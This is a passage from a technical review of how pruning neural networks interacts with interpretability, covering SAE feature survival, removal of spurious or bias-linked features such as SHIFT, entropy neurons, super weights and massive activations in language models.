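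In the other study, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), Suwal, Clifford and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They removed up to 70% of the weights, resetting the remaining ones to their initial values each time. Accuracy stayed close to the original 84.15% throughout and was highest, at 85.58%, with 30% of the weights removed.

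Light pruning made the attribution maps more concentrated. It also made some of them more faithful, meaning that hiding the highlighted pixels reduced accuracy more. Maps based on simple gradients were most faithful with 20% of the weights removed, while maps from integrated gradients improved most with 50 to 70% removed. At those higher levels, some maps looked noisier.

The concepts inside the network became less clear over the same range. Suwal and colleagues used CRAFT, a method that breaks a layer's activity on small image crops into a few recurring patterns and estimates how much each one affects the prediction. In the unpruned network, the most important pattern for the "parachute" class corresponded to brightly coloured canopies against blue sky. From 30% pruning, crops of parachutes increasingly shared a pattern with water scenes and unrelated textures. At 70%, most of the patterns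 were mixed or irrelevant, though accuracy had fallen by only 0.16 points.

This seems to contradict Frankle and Bau, who found that labels held steady as long as accuracy did. But both results could be right, because CRAFT looks for patterns across many neurons, while Network Dissection labels each neuron separately. The evidence from CRAFT is also much weaker, since it consists of the team's own interpretation of image crops from one class in one small network. If the result holds more widely, ordinary pruning can make a network harder to understand without a noticeable drop in accuracy. One would expect the opposite if the parts the network didn't need were the uninterpretable ones.

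### Rare and common features in language models

In language models, researchers have mostly studied how pruning affects SAE features rather than individual neurons. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three small models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B) once each, without retraining.

They compared magnitude pruning with a method called Wanda, which also considers how strong a weight's input usually is. Its score for the weight from input j to output i is

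S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ measures the size of input j over a sample of text. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its input is typically 10, while another is 0.5 and its input is typically 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight and changes the output by about 1. Wanda scores the weights at 1.0 and 0.5, removes the 0.5 weight and changes the output by only about 0.5.

Borobia and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the original and pruned versions of each model. They counted an original feature as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match by direction in activation space, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then divided the original model's features into five equal groups by how often they were active.

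The table gives the percentage survival rates for the rarest and most frequent groups. It also gives perplexity (lower is better), which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between when it predicts the next one.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude, 30% | 64.2 → 333 | 76.0 | 14.6 |
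| Gemma 3, Wanda, 30% | 64.2 → 822 | 85.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemma 3, Wanda, 50% | 64.2 → 34,020 | 65.2 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3 | 22.9 |

Rare features survived pruning far more often than frequent ones. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features carry generic information, such as common grammatical patterns, and share many weights with other features, so pruning is more likely to disturb them. Rare features may depend on fewer shared weights. If this is right, pruning changes a language model's generic features first and leaves its specialised ones mostly intact.

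The study reports a rank correlation of −1.0 between frequency and survival in 11 of 17 conditions, but each correlation covers only five groups. Five survival rates would line up in that exact order by chance once in 120 times. The correlation also doesn't measure how much survival drops as frequency rises. The 11 results aren't independent either, because the conditions share models and SAEs.

A more serious problem is that SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds shared only 1.1 to 3.9% of their features by the same matching rule, while 50 to 80% of features matched between original and lightly pruned models. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference when comparing original and pruned models. If the SAE for the pruned model also started from seed 0, both SAEs began with the same random directions, which could explain the strange result that two different models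 matched so much better than one model matched itself. They instead treat the gap as confirmation that they are measuring the effects of pruning.

Starting both SAEs from the same seed could by itself make rare features appear to survive pruning better than frequent ones. A rarely active feature gets few updates during training, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both SAEs and count as surviving whatever pruning did to the model. One could check this by training two SAEs on the unpruned model from the same seed, with the text in a different order for each. If rare features again matched better than frequent ones, pruning would not be the cause.

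The perplexity figures also conflict with the text's claim that Wanda consistently outperforms magnitude pruning. On Gemma 3, Wanda did worse with 20, 30 and 40% of the weights removed, with perplexities of 286, 822 and 9,315, against 93.8, 333 and 4,472 for magnitude pruning. Wanda did better only at 50% and above, where both pruned models were useless. Either the table contains an error, or Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning (67% against 52% overall, with 30% of the weights removed) even though it damaged the model more.

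Llama still worked nearly as well as before after Wanda removed 30% of its weights, so its figures are the most relevant to the pruning claim. In that model, 95.7% of the rarest features survived, compared with 56.5% of the most frequent. The figures of 76.0% and 14.6% come from a model whose perplexity had risen fivefold, so pruning had removed much that the model needed.

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features had more effect on the model's predictions. They set features to zero one at a time, using the 100 with the closest matches and the 100 with the poorest, and measured how far the predictions moved with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average divergence was 0.695 for the features that survived best and 0.696 for those that survived worst. The other models gave similarly close results, and the team concluded that survival doesn't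 predict causal importance.

This test may not have been able to detect a difference. Only 64 of the SAE's 9,216 features are active on each word, so removing a single feature should usually have little effect on a prediction, but the measured effects were large. The procedure also replaces the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction, which missed 36.7% of the variance. If the comparison was with the untouched model, as the description suggests, this replacement probably caused most of each measured effect, and it is the same for both groups. Subtracting the effect of the reconstruction alone would show how much the features mattered.

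These results don't show whether pruning removes unreadable features first, because Borobia and colleagues didn't score how readable any feature was. Frequency is a poor substitute for such a score, since a feature for a common grammatical pattern may be easy to describe and a rare feature may be obscure.

### When an SAE still works after pruning

An early study by Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, suggested that researchers can keep using a model's labelled SAE features after pruning. They removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with Wanda and found that, on the pruned models, the original models' SAEs did only slightly worse than newly trained ones.

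However, good reconstruction doesn't mean that a pruned model still works. Borobia and colleagues applied a publicly available SAE for Gemma 3 to the version from which Wanda had removed half the weights. The SAE left only 2.4% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. But the pruned model's perplexity was 34,020, which means it could no longer predict text. This resembles the GoogLeNet networks that scored well for readability despite an accuracy of 0.1%.

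In August 2026, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, tried to work out when an SAE from the dense (unpruned) model remains valid. They start with a layer that multiplies its input x_in by a weight matrix W. If pruning changes the matrix by ΔW, the layer's output shifts by δ = ΔW · x_in. They then assume that the SAE, f, never changes its output by more than L times the change in its input. It follows that

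‖x′ − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − f(x)‖ + (1 + L) · ‖δ‖

where x is the original output and x′ = x + δ is the output after pruning. The left side is the SAE's error on the pruned model. It can exceed the original error by at most ‖δ‖, because the target has moved, plus L · ‖δ‖, because the SAE's reconstruction has moved too.

The average size of the shift, squared, is what they call the perturbation energy:

ε² = E‖ΔW · x_in‖² = Σ_k λ_k · ‖ΔW · v_k‖²

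The v_k are perpendicular directions in the layer's input, and λ_k is the average squared size of the input along each one. Changing the weights does more damage along directions where the input is usually large. Magnitude pruning doesn't use the input, and Wanda uses the size of each input separately. SparseGPT also uses how the inputs vary together, so it should give the lowest ε².

The measured energies followed this order. In the early layers of Gemma 2 2B with half the weights removed, ε² was 57.4 for magnitude pruning, 31.9 for Wanda and 26.7 for SparseGPT. The table shows how well the original SAEs worked on the pruned models, averaged over all 26 layers.

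| Test (higher is better) | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions preserved | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Variance explained | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Removing a spurious cue | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Affecting only the intended class | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The last two rows test whether a researcher can still use the SAE to change what the model does. In one test, the researcher tries to break a shortcut that a classifier has learned, such as guessing a person's profession from their gender, by switching off the SAE's gender features. The other checks whether switching off the features for one class, such as book reviews, leaves the other classes unaffected. Magnitude pruning reduced the score on this second test by 71%, and even Wanda reduced it by 27%, while the score for preserving the model's predictions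 hardly changed. So an SAE can appear to fit a pruned model when its features no longer do what their labels suggest.

The evidence for the theory is less consistent than Gupte and colleagues claim. They write that magnitude pruning did worst "without exception" across all metrics and layers, but their detailed results include many exceptions. In layers 22 and 23, for instance, removing a spurious cue worked better after magnitude pruning than after Wanda, and better than in the unpruned model. SparseGPT also had lower perturbation energy than Wanda, yet Wanda did better on nearly every average for Gemma 2 2B. This shows that perturbation energy doesn't determine the damage, though it doesn't contradict the inequality, which only limits how bad the reconstruction can get.

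The middle layers are a further difficulty because they had the lowest perturbation energy but generally suffered the most damage. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to disturbances carried forward from earlier layers. Removing fewer weights from the early layers and more from the later ones helped the model itself, lowering its perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda at the same average sparsity. The inequality may also not apply to the main experiments, because the SAEs for Gemma 2 keep each feature at zero until its input reaches a threshold and then switch it on at a positive value. Near the threshold, a tiny change in input can cause a jump in output, so no fixed L exists.

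These experiments removed individual weights, and the theory doesn't yet cover removing whole neurons. But pruning by interpretability would face the same problem, because deleting a neuron also changes the input to every later layer. Labels and SAE features from the original network may no longer be accurate after the first round of pruning, so anyone doing several rounds would need to rescore the remaining neurons before each new one.

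## Removing neurons judged spurious or harmful

Removing parts of a network can improve its results when researchers have evidence that those parts do harm. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 report such gains, some much larger than the 0.41 points in the land-cover experiment. In each study, the researchers chose what to remove because of its effect on the network's answers or because they could tell what it responded to, not because it was uninterpretable.

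### Pruning the most influential neurons

*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* uses only ten examples of a new task to try to remove the neurons behind shortcuts, which language models often rely on. For instance, a model may have learned to associate certain keywords with certain answers to multiple-choice questions. This shortcut helps on data where the association holds but hurts on other data.

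Each neuron in these models has a gate, a set of weights that controls how much of its signal gets through. With the gate's weights at zero, the neuron outputs nothing. The method scores neuron j on question q by

IG(j, q) = w_j · ∫₀¹ ∂M(q; αw_j) / ∂w_j dα

where w_j stands for the gate's weights and M is the model's highest output score, the one for the answer it favours. This is integrated gradients applied to a neuron's weights instead of the model's input. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from off to fully on. If only that neuron's weights change, the integral equals M with the neuron minus M without it. The score therefore measures how strongly a neuron supports the model's favoured answer, whether or not that answer is right. Scoring all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 took 4.68 seconds per question, which is too fast for switching each one on separately, so the actual scores are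 probably approximations.

The rest of the procedure is a search:

1. Average each neuron's score over ten questions from the task's training data.
2. In one layer, remove the 5% of neurons with the highest scores and measure accuracy on the same ten questions. Repeat with larger shares, up to 40%.
3. Restore the layer and do the same in every other layer.
4. Keep the layer and share that gave the highest accuracy.

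The scoring needs no labelled data, but the second step does, because measuring accuracy requires the correct answers. The paper nevertheless presents the method as needing no labelled data.

The team tested chat versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of them.

| Task | Llama 3.1, before | Llama 3.1, after | Qwen2.5, before | Qwen2.5, after |
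|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (XNLI) | 59.34 | 61.03 | 65.66 | 70.45 |
| Knowledge in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 63.54 | 66.78 | 70.17 | 74.59 |
| Sentiment, two classes (SST2) | 88.87 | 92.14 | 87.61 | 90.36 |
| Sentiment, five classes (SST5) | 48.83 | 50.70 | 42.53 | 52.85 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 75.19 | 82.35 | 82.04 | 84.43 |
| Cause and effect (Balanced COPA) | 88.80 | 95.20 | 96.80 | 97.40 |

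Removing the selected neurons raised accuracy in all 23 combinations of model and English-language task, while removing random neurons changed it by at most 0.04 points in the two models shown. In a version of the cause-and-effect task in eight other languages, Llama 2 gained up to 6.2 points (in Italian) but nothing in Thai.

The result was stable, even though ten questions seem too few for choosing among 32 layers and eight shares. Ten questions allow only 11 possible accuracies, so many of the 256 settings must tie. With five different random sets of ten questions, Llama 3.1's accuracy on BoolQ averaged 82.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. When the team used only questions that the model already answered correctly, accuracy rose further, to 85.25%. This is odd, because the search then had no errors to correct and could only rule out settings that caused new ones.

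The random control is less informative than it looks, because most neurons have little effect on any one answer, so removing a random selection should neither help nor hurt much. A stronger control would remove neurons that are as influential as the targeted ones but chosen differently. The paper also doesn't report whether random pruning used the same search over layers and shares of neurons removed. If it didn't, some of targeted pruning's advantage may come from the search.

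It is also unclear whether the removed neurons implemented shortcuts. The team infers this from the rise in accuracy and doesn't identify a particular shortcut. The neurons might instead have made the model give one answer too often. The prompt for BoolQ asks whether the passage contains the answer to the question, but the correct labels are the yes-or-no answers to the question itself. A model that took the prompt literally would say "yes" too often, and removing the neurons that most support its favoured answer might correct this without improving its reasoning. Counting the "yes" answers before and after pruning would test this explanation.

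Each pruned model was tested only on the task that guided its pruning. The paper's "generalization" is therefore adaptation to one new task, and the effect of pruning on other tasks is unknown. For BoolQ, the best results in Llama 3.1 came from removing about 35% of one layer, or about 5,000 neurons, some of which may well be useful for writing code or translating.

The paper's method removes the neurons with the "highest explainability scores". These scores measure how much credit an explanation technique assigns to each neuron, not how easy the neuron is to understand, and nobody tried to describe the neurons. Removing them is the reverse of pruning whatever remains unexplained. A high score also didn't show that a neuron was harmful, so the team had to test accuracy to tell harmful neurons from essential ones. In some layers, removing the top-scoring neurons made the model worse, and the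 team concluded that those neurons were essential.

### "Interpretability-aware" pruning of medical classifiers

*Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis* also ranks neurons by attribution rather than readability, but removes the lowest-ranked ones. It computes the scores from ten training images per class, using three attribution methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The latter works backwards from the prediction, dividing credit for it among the neurons in each layer.

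The team pruned two convolutional networks and a vision transformer on four medical data sets, including X-rays and ultrasound images of fetuses. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the best of the three methods, removing 15% of the neurons left average accuracy within about 0.1 points of the original. Removing 30% lowered it by 1.6 to 2.7 points, depending on how the team chose the sample images. Removing 50% lowered it by about 20 points, and removing 70% by nearly 40.

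These averages don't fit well with the paper's claim that 40 to 50% of a network can be pruned without loss. The claim may hold for some combinations of network and data set. The vision transformers often kept their accuracy beyond 65% pruning, while the ResNet-50s were usually stable only up to 30%, so a hospital would have to test its own network. The main results also include no comparison with removing random neurons or small weights. The rows labelled "random" refer to how the team picked the images used for scoring.

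The paper reports slight increases in accuracy in some settings and attributes them to the removal of misleading neurons. The language-model study gives much the same explanation for removing neurons from the opposite end of the ranking. Both explanations could be right, because attribution measures how much a neuron supports a prediction, and when that prediction is a wrong diagnosis, the neurons that support it do harm while those that count against it help. The paper also says that pruning makes the networks more transparent, but its experiments measure only accuracy and efficiency.

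### Removing features that people judged irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had people decide what to remove. Their method, SHIFT, is for classifiers that have learned to use an unintended cue. They tested it on a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

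The classifier was a simple linear one that used the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues first used SAEs to re-express that activity as features, then estimated how much each feature affected the classifier:

effect = m(x with the feature set to 0) − m(x)

Here x is a biography and m is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct profession. If removing a feature lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, m rises from about 0.11 to 0.51 and the effect is about 0.41. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the team approximated the effects using gradients.

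This left 67 influential features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when it was removed. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. The table compares the results on the balanced test data. If a classifier ignores gender, guesses of gender based on its output should be right about 50% of the time.

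| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing the 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| After removing 55 neurons linked to gender | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the features raised accuracy by 26.6 points, and retraining added another 4.6. The retraining used the original biased biographies, in which gender still predicted profession perfectly. If much information about gender had remained, the classifier could have learned to use it again. But its accuracy on gender fell slightly, which is good evidence that the removal had worked. The final classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its accuracy on the worst group was 2.9 points lower.

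Because its test data are balanced, this experiment tests a spurious cue much better than the EuroSAT experiment with "pink" and "purple" neurons, which never broke the link between colour and land cover. Accuracy on biographies like those in the training data can mislead, because the original classifier could do very well on them by using gender, and removing the gender features could only have lowered its score.

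Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure on individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them and so couldn't tell which to remove. Pruning every neuron that nobody could describe would have removed nearly all of them. The table's row for neurons comes from an automatic method that used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons most involved in predicting gender. Removing these worked much less well than removing features, even though the method used labels that SHIFT doesn't need. One explanation is that information about gender was spread over many neurons that also had other functions, so removing 55 of them left much of that information in place and damaged those other functions.

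A later Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task is too easy to show that SHIFT is useful. Removing only the ten features closest to the model's input, which mostly reflect individual words, gave an accuracy of 85.6%. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training biographies and training a new classifier on the remaining text gave 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. But that classifier used an earlier layer of the model than Marks and colleagues did. On their layer, deleting the words gave only 86.5%.

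Deleting gendered words works only if someone already knows that gender is the problem, whereas a person inspecting features could discover an unexpected cue. The original experiment doesn't test that advantage well, because the people judging the features had built the biased data and knew what to look for.

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether removing SAE features from a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, could reduce stereotypes without reducing the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. Removing features chosen by attribution reduced stereotypes that link professions with race and gender, while the model could still recognise the groups from names. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better, so no single method was best for every kind of bias.

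### Dropping irrelevant features from probes

Removal helped much less in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a language model's internal activity. Some probes used a few SAE features of Gemma 2 9B as input. These probes did poorly when the test texts differed from the training texts, possibly because they relied on features with no real connection to the task.

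To test this, the team took three tasks on which the probes had generalised badly and chose the eight features that best separated the two classes in each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The prompt for o1 also described how the test texts would differ from the training texts, so o1 had some information about the test set when it ranked the features. The team then trained probes on the one to eight highest-ranked features. Dropping a feature in this experiment removes one of the probe's inputs and leaves the language model unchanged.

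Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Cutting eight features to one raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024 in one task and by 0.052 in a logical entailment task. Pruning failed in the third task, identifying politicians. The main text reports that the AUC "increases" by 0.077, but it also states that this task needs all eight features, so the figure must be a decrease.

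The 0.024 gain came from a task in which the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The training sentences were in English and the altered ones in French. The highest-ranked feature, described as mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUC of 0.999 on English text but only 0.640 on French. Dropping the other seven features therefore recovered very little of the AUC lost in the change of language. Random error also matters. Each task had 300 altered examples, and if these were evenly split between the classes, an AUC of 0.64 would have a standard error of about 0.03.

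The relevance ranking also poorly predicted which features would work in French. The feature ranked last, described as laboratory equipment and materials, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences, 0.648. Kantamneni and colleagues write that the ranking roughly follows performance on the altered texts, but the rank correlation is about 0.75 for the first seven features and only 0.17 for all eight. Either the last feature's description was wrong or the feature picked up an accidental cue in the French sentences.

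### Checking a removal against a description

The living-room feature was relevant to the task and had a reasonable description, but it failed in French. The description helped the team find out why. A feature that represents living rooms should respond to the phrase in any language, so the team translated the phrase into 15 languages. The feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one, so "mentions of living rooms in English" would have been a better label.

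Other descriptions in the same study were wrong. One feature was labelled as names of researchers and scientific authors, but it alone had an AUC of 0.989 on a task about Italy. Someone pruning irrelevant features by their labels would have deleted the most useful one. But a researcher can test the label before removing anything, by comparing how the feature responds to texts about Italy and texts about scientists.

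A description also helps researchers decide which losses to test for after removing a neuron or feature. If they remove a feature for gender stereotypes, an obvious risk is that the model will no longer recognise gender where it matters. Shan and Mueller tested for a loss of this kind. Without a description, researchers can still measure accuracy on existing benchmarks, but they can't tell which additional test would reveal the damage. The same is true of the thousands of neurons removed from Llama 3.1 for their high attribution scores, since nobody knows what else those neurons did.

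## Hard-to-describe neurons that language models depend on

Some neurons in language models have no apparent topic but affect the output in ways that common tests don't measure. The best-studied examples change how confident a model is in its prediction but rarely change the prediction itself.

### How a neuron can change only the model's confidence

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises this list, x, and multiplies it by a matrix W_U to give every possible token a score, or logit. Leaving out some learned constants,

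logits = W_U · (x − mean(x)) / std(x)

where std(x) is the standard deviation of the numbers in x. This normalisation step is known as LayerNorm. A final function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied last-layer neurons that earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible tokens, so low entropy means high confidence. These neurons have unusually large output weights but seem to have almost no effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these would probably have shrunk if they weren't useful.

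The unembedding matrix, W_U, maps some directions in the residual stream to nearly zero. In GPT-2 Small, this is true of about a dozen of the 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those. Their output barely affects the logits directly, but it increases std(x), so LayerNorm divides the whole residual stream by a larger number. This moves the logits closer together and makes the probabilities more even.

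For example, suppose that x has a mean of zero and a length of 3, and that the logits of the two leading tokens differ by 2. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the first has a probability of 88%. Now an entropy neuron adds 4 units in an ignored direction at right angles to x. The length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, the gap between the logits shrinks to 2 × 3/5 = 1.2, and the first token's probability falls to 77%. It still leads, because all the logits have shrunk by the same factor.

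To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their mean activation, once with LayerNorm working normally and once with its divisor held constant. In GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss depended on the divisor. The share was 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, so the mechanism matters less there. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) further supports the account, finding that ablating the top three entropy neurons had no measurable effect on a version of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm.

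### What the model loses without these neurons

On ordinary text, ablating the same three neurons in the normal GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the average loss by only 0.1%.

The effect can be much larger when text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, they stopped the strongest entropy neuron from rising above its average activation in the first half, which lowered entropy by up to 70%. A similar intervention on naturally occurring repetitions lowered it by up to 20%.

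This neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but lowers it much more when the model is confidently wrong. In the example above, the neuron raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.26 if the leading token is correct and lowers it from 2.13 to 1.46 if the other token is correct. It therefore reduces the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 17% of the time in such cases. These increases and decreases partly cancel out, which helps explain why average loss can change so little when entropy changes.

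A test that checks only whether the model's top answer is correct would miss nearly all of this. A calibration test compares the model's probabilities with how often it is right. If the model in the example is right 77% of the time, it is well calibrated with the neuron. Without the neuron, it would assign its answer a probability of 88% and still be right 77% of the time. Removing the neuron would also affect any text sampled from the model's probabilities.

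Stolfo and colleagues measured entropy and loss but didn't test calibration, and they acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence. Removing the neurons would make a well-calibrated model overconfident, but it might improve a model that is too cautious.

*INTRYGUE* (2026) found a similar effect in question answering. Ablating the top 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it. The random neurons probably had smaller weights, so neurons with equally large weights would be a fairer control. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified mostly the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The neurons were too similar to explain why the two versions differ in confidence, so other parts of the model must affect it too.

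### Why their descriptions may fail

None of these studies scored how interpretable entropy neurons are, but pruning by interpretability would plausibly remove them, because at least some respond to what the model is doing rather than to a topic. The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small depends on induction heads, parts of the model that detect a repeated passage and continue it. Its average activation during repeated text was about 9. This fell to about 4 when Stolfo and colleagues disabled the most important induction head, but only to about 8 when they replaced that head's output with its average output during repetition. The neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is repeating.

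"Text is repeating" is a good description, but a describer might not find it by looking at the tokens that activate the neuron most, because those could be about anything. The describer would need enough of the preceding text to detect the repetition, and the method would have to allow descriptions that aren't topics.

Stolfo and colleagues found a similar problem with another group, which they call token frequency neurons. These move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. One such neuron in Pythia 410M makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This lowers the model's confidence because its predictions already favoured common tokens more than their frequencies justified. A list of the tokens this neuron promotes would show many unrelated rare ones, even though its effect has a simple statistical description.

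### Single weights and very large activations

Removing a single weight can do far more damage than removing an entropy neuron. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set between one and six weights to zero in each of five models. Yu and colleagues had located these "super weights" in an earlier study by looking for spikes in activation. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) and percent accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

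| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |

OLMo-7B could no longer predict text, but it still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly. To answer correctly, the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than a few fixed alternatives, which it can do even when it can't write a sentence. A pruning study that reported only this kind of accuracy would have greatly underestimated the damage.

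Removing the largest weights from five other models made no measurable difference, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights aren't universal. But they didn't look for activation spikes in those models, so the result shows that a large weight isn't necessarily a super weight, but doesn't rule out super weights in those models.

Pruning neurons can remove the effect of a super weight. Most super weights lie in the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream, and each weight in that matrix multiplies the activation of one neuron. If pruning sets that activation to zero, the super weight has no effect. Nobody seems to have checked whether the neurons that feed into super weights have good descriptions.

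Super weights help produce massive activations, which are a few coordinates of the residual stream with values 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026). *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as nearly constant and as appearing mostly at the first token or at delimiters. Their size depends little on the text's content, so a describer looking for a topic would find none. Their class selectivity would also be close to zero, because they would be about equally large for every class of text.

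*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) compares massive activations to built-in bias terms, and cites evidence that disturbing the weights linked to them makes performance collapse. Holding a coordinate with a massive activation at its usual value for the first token should do little harm, since it hardly varies there. Setting it to zero, as pruning a neuron normally does, could be disastrous.

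Massive activations seem to support attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention despite carrying little information. Sinks may be useful because they limit how much information the model mixes between tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) prevented the massive activation in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's neurons add at the first token. No attention sinks then formed in any layer.

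But models may not need massive activations in their usual form. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that changing the attention mechanism suppressed them while the attention sinks remained. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), making the first token's representation less rigid weakened the sinks and improved performance. As with class selectivity, a trained model can depend on something that a model designed or trained differently could do without.

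### SAE features that are active on many tokens

SAE features are supposed to be active on only a few tokens, but some are active on 10 to 50% of all tokens. These dense features are hard to describe from the tokens that activate them, and many researchers suspected they were by-products of training the SAE. Some added training penalties to remove them.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the activity of layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as usual. The dense features therefore reflect something in the language model's own activity. The experiment changed the new SAE's training data rather than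 the running model, so it doesn't show whether the model needs those directions.

A second experiment bears on that question. About 40% of the dense features in the same SAE lie partly in the directions that W_U maps to nearly zero. The tokens they promote are mostly obscure ones that rarely appeared in training, so a describer would have little information to use. Sun and colleagues removed these directions one at a time from the running model. Some removals changed the entropy of the predictions much more than removing random features did, and one had an especially large effect. The effect shrank when they held the normalisation constant, as it had for entropy neurons. Other removals made almost no difference, so not every feature of this kind matters.

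Other dense features have simple descriptions but don't represent topics. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. In layer 25, 20% of the dense features raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One would expect features like these to be active often, because predicting the next token always requires information about the current position in the sentence.

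The middle layers contain features whose meaning seems to change from one text to another. One pair of features corresponded to facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one passage, but to healthcare and press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature of such a pair or the other, and used a language model to judge which feature the resulting text resembled more. For the 11 pairs with the strongest results, the judge rated 2 to 5% of the texts as unclear when it saw examples of the features from the same passage, and 53 to 80% when the examples came from other passages. These features would look meaningless if one label had to fit all texts, although their effect within each text is fairly specific.

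Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features. They think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of ordinary features, so the original suspicion could still be correct for those features.

### How the label depends on the describer

Language models also contain neurons that do respond to topics but get poor descriptions because they respond to several. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, describe these neurons with several descriptions instead of one:

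1. GPT-4o looks at the passages that activate a neuron most and drafts a broad explanation.
2. It splits the draft into separate conditions, such as "the text mentions a calculation".
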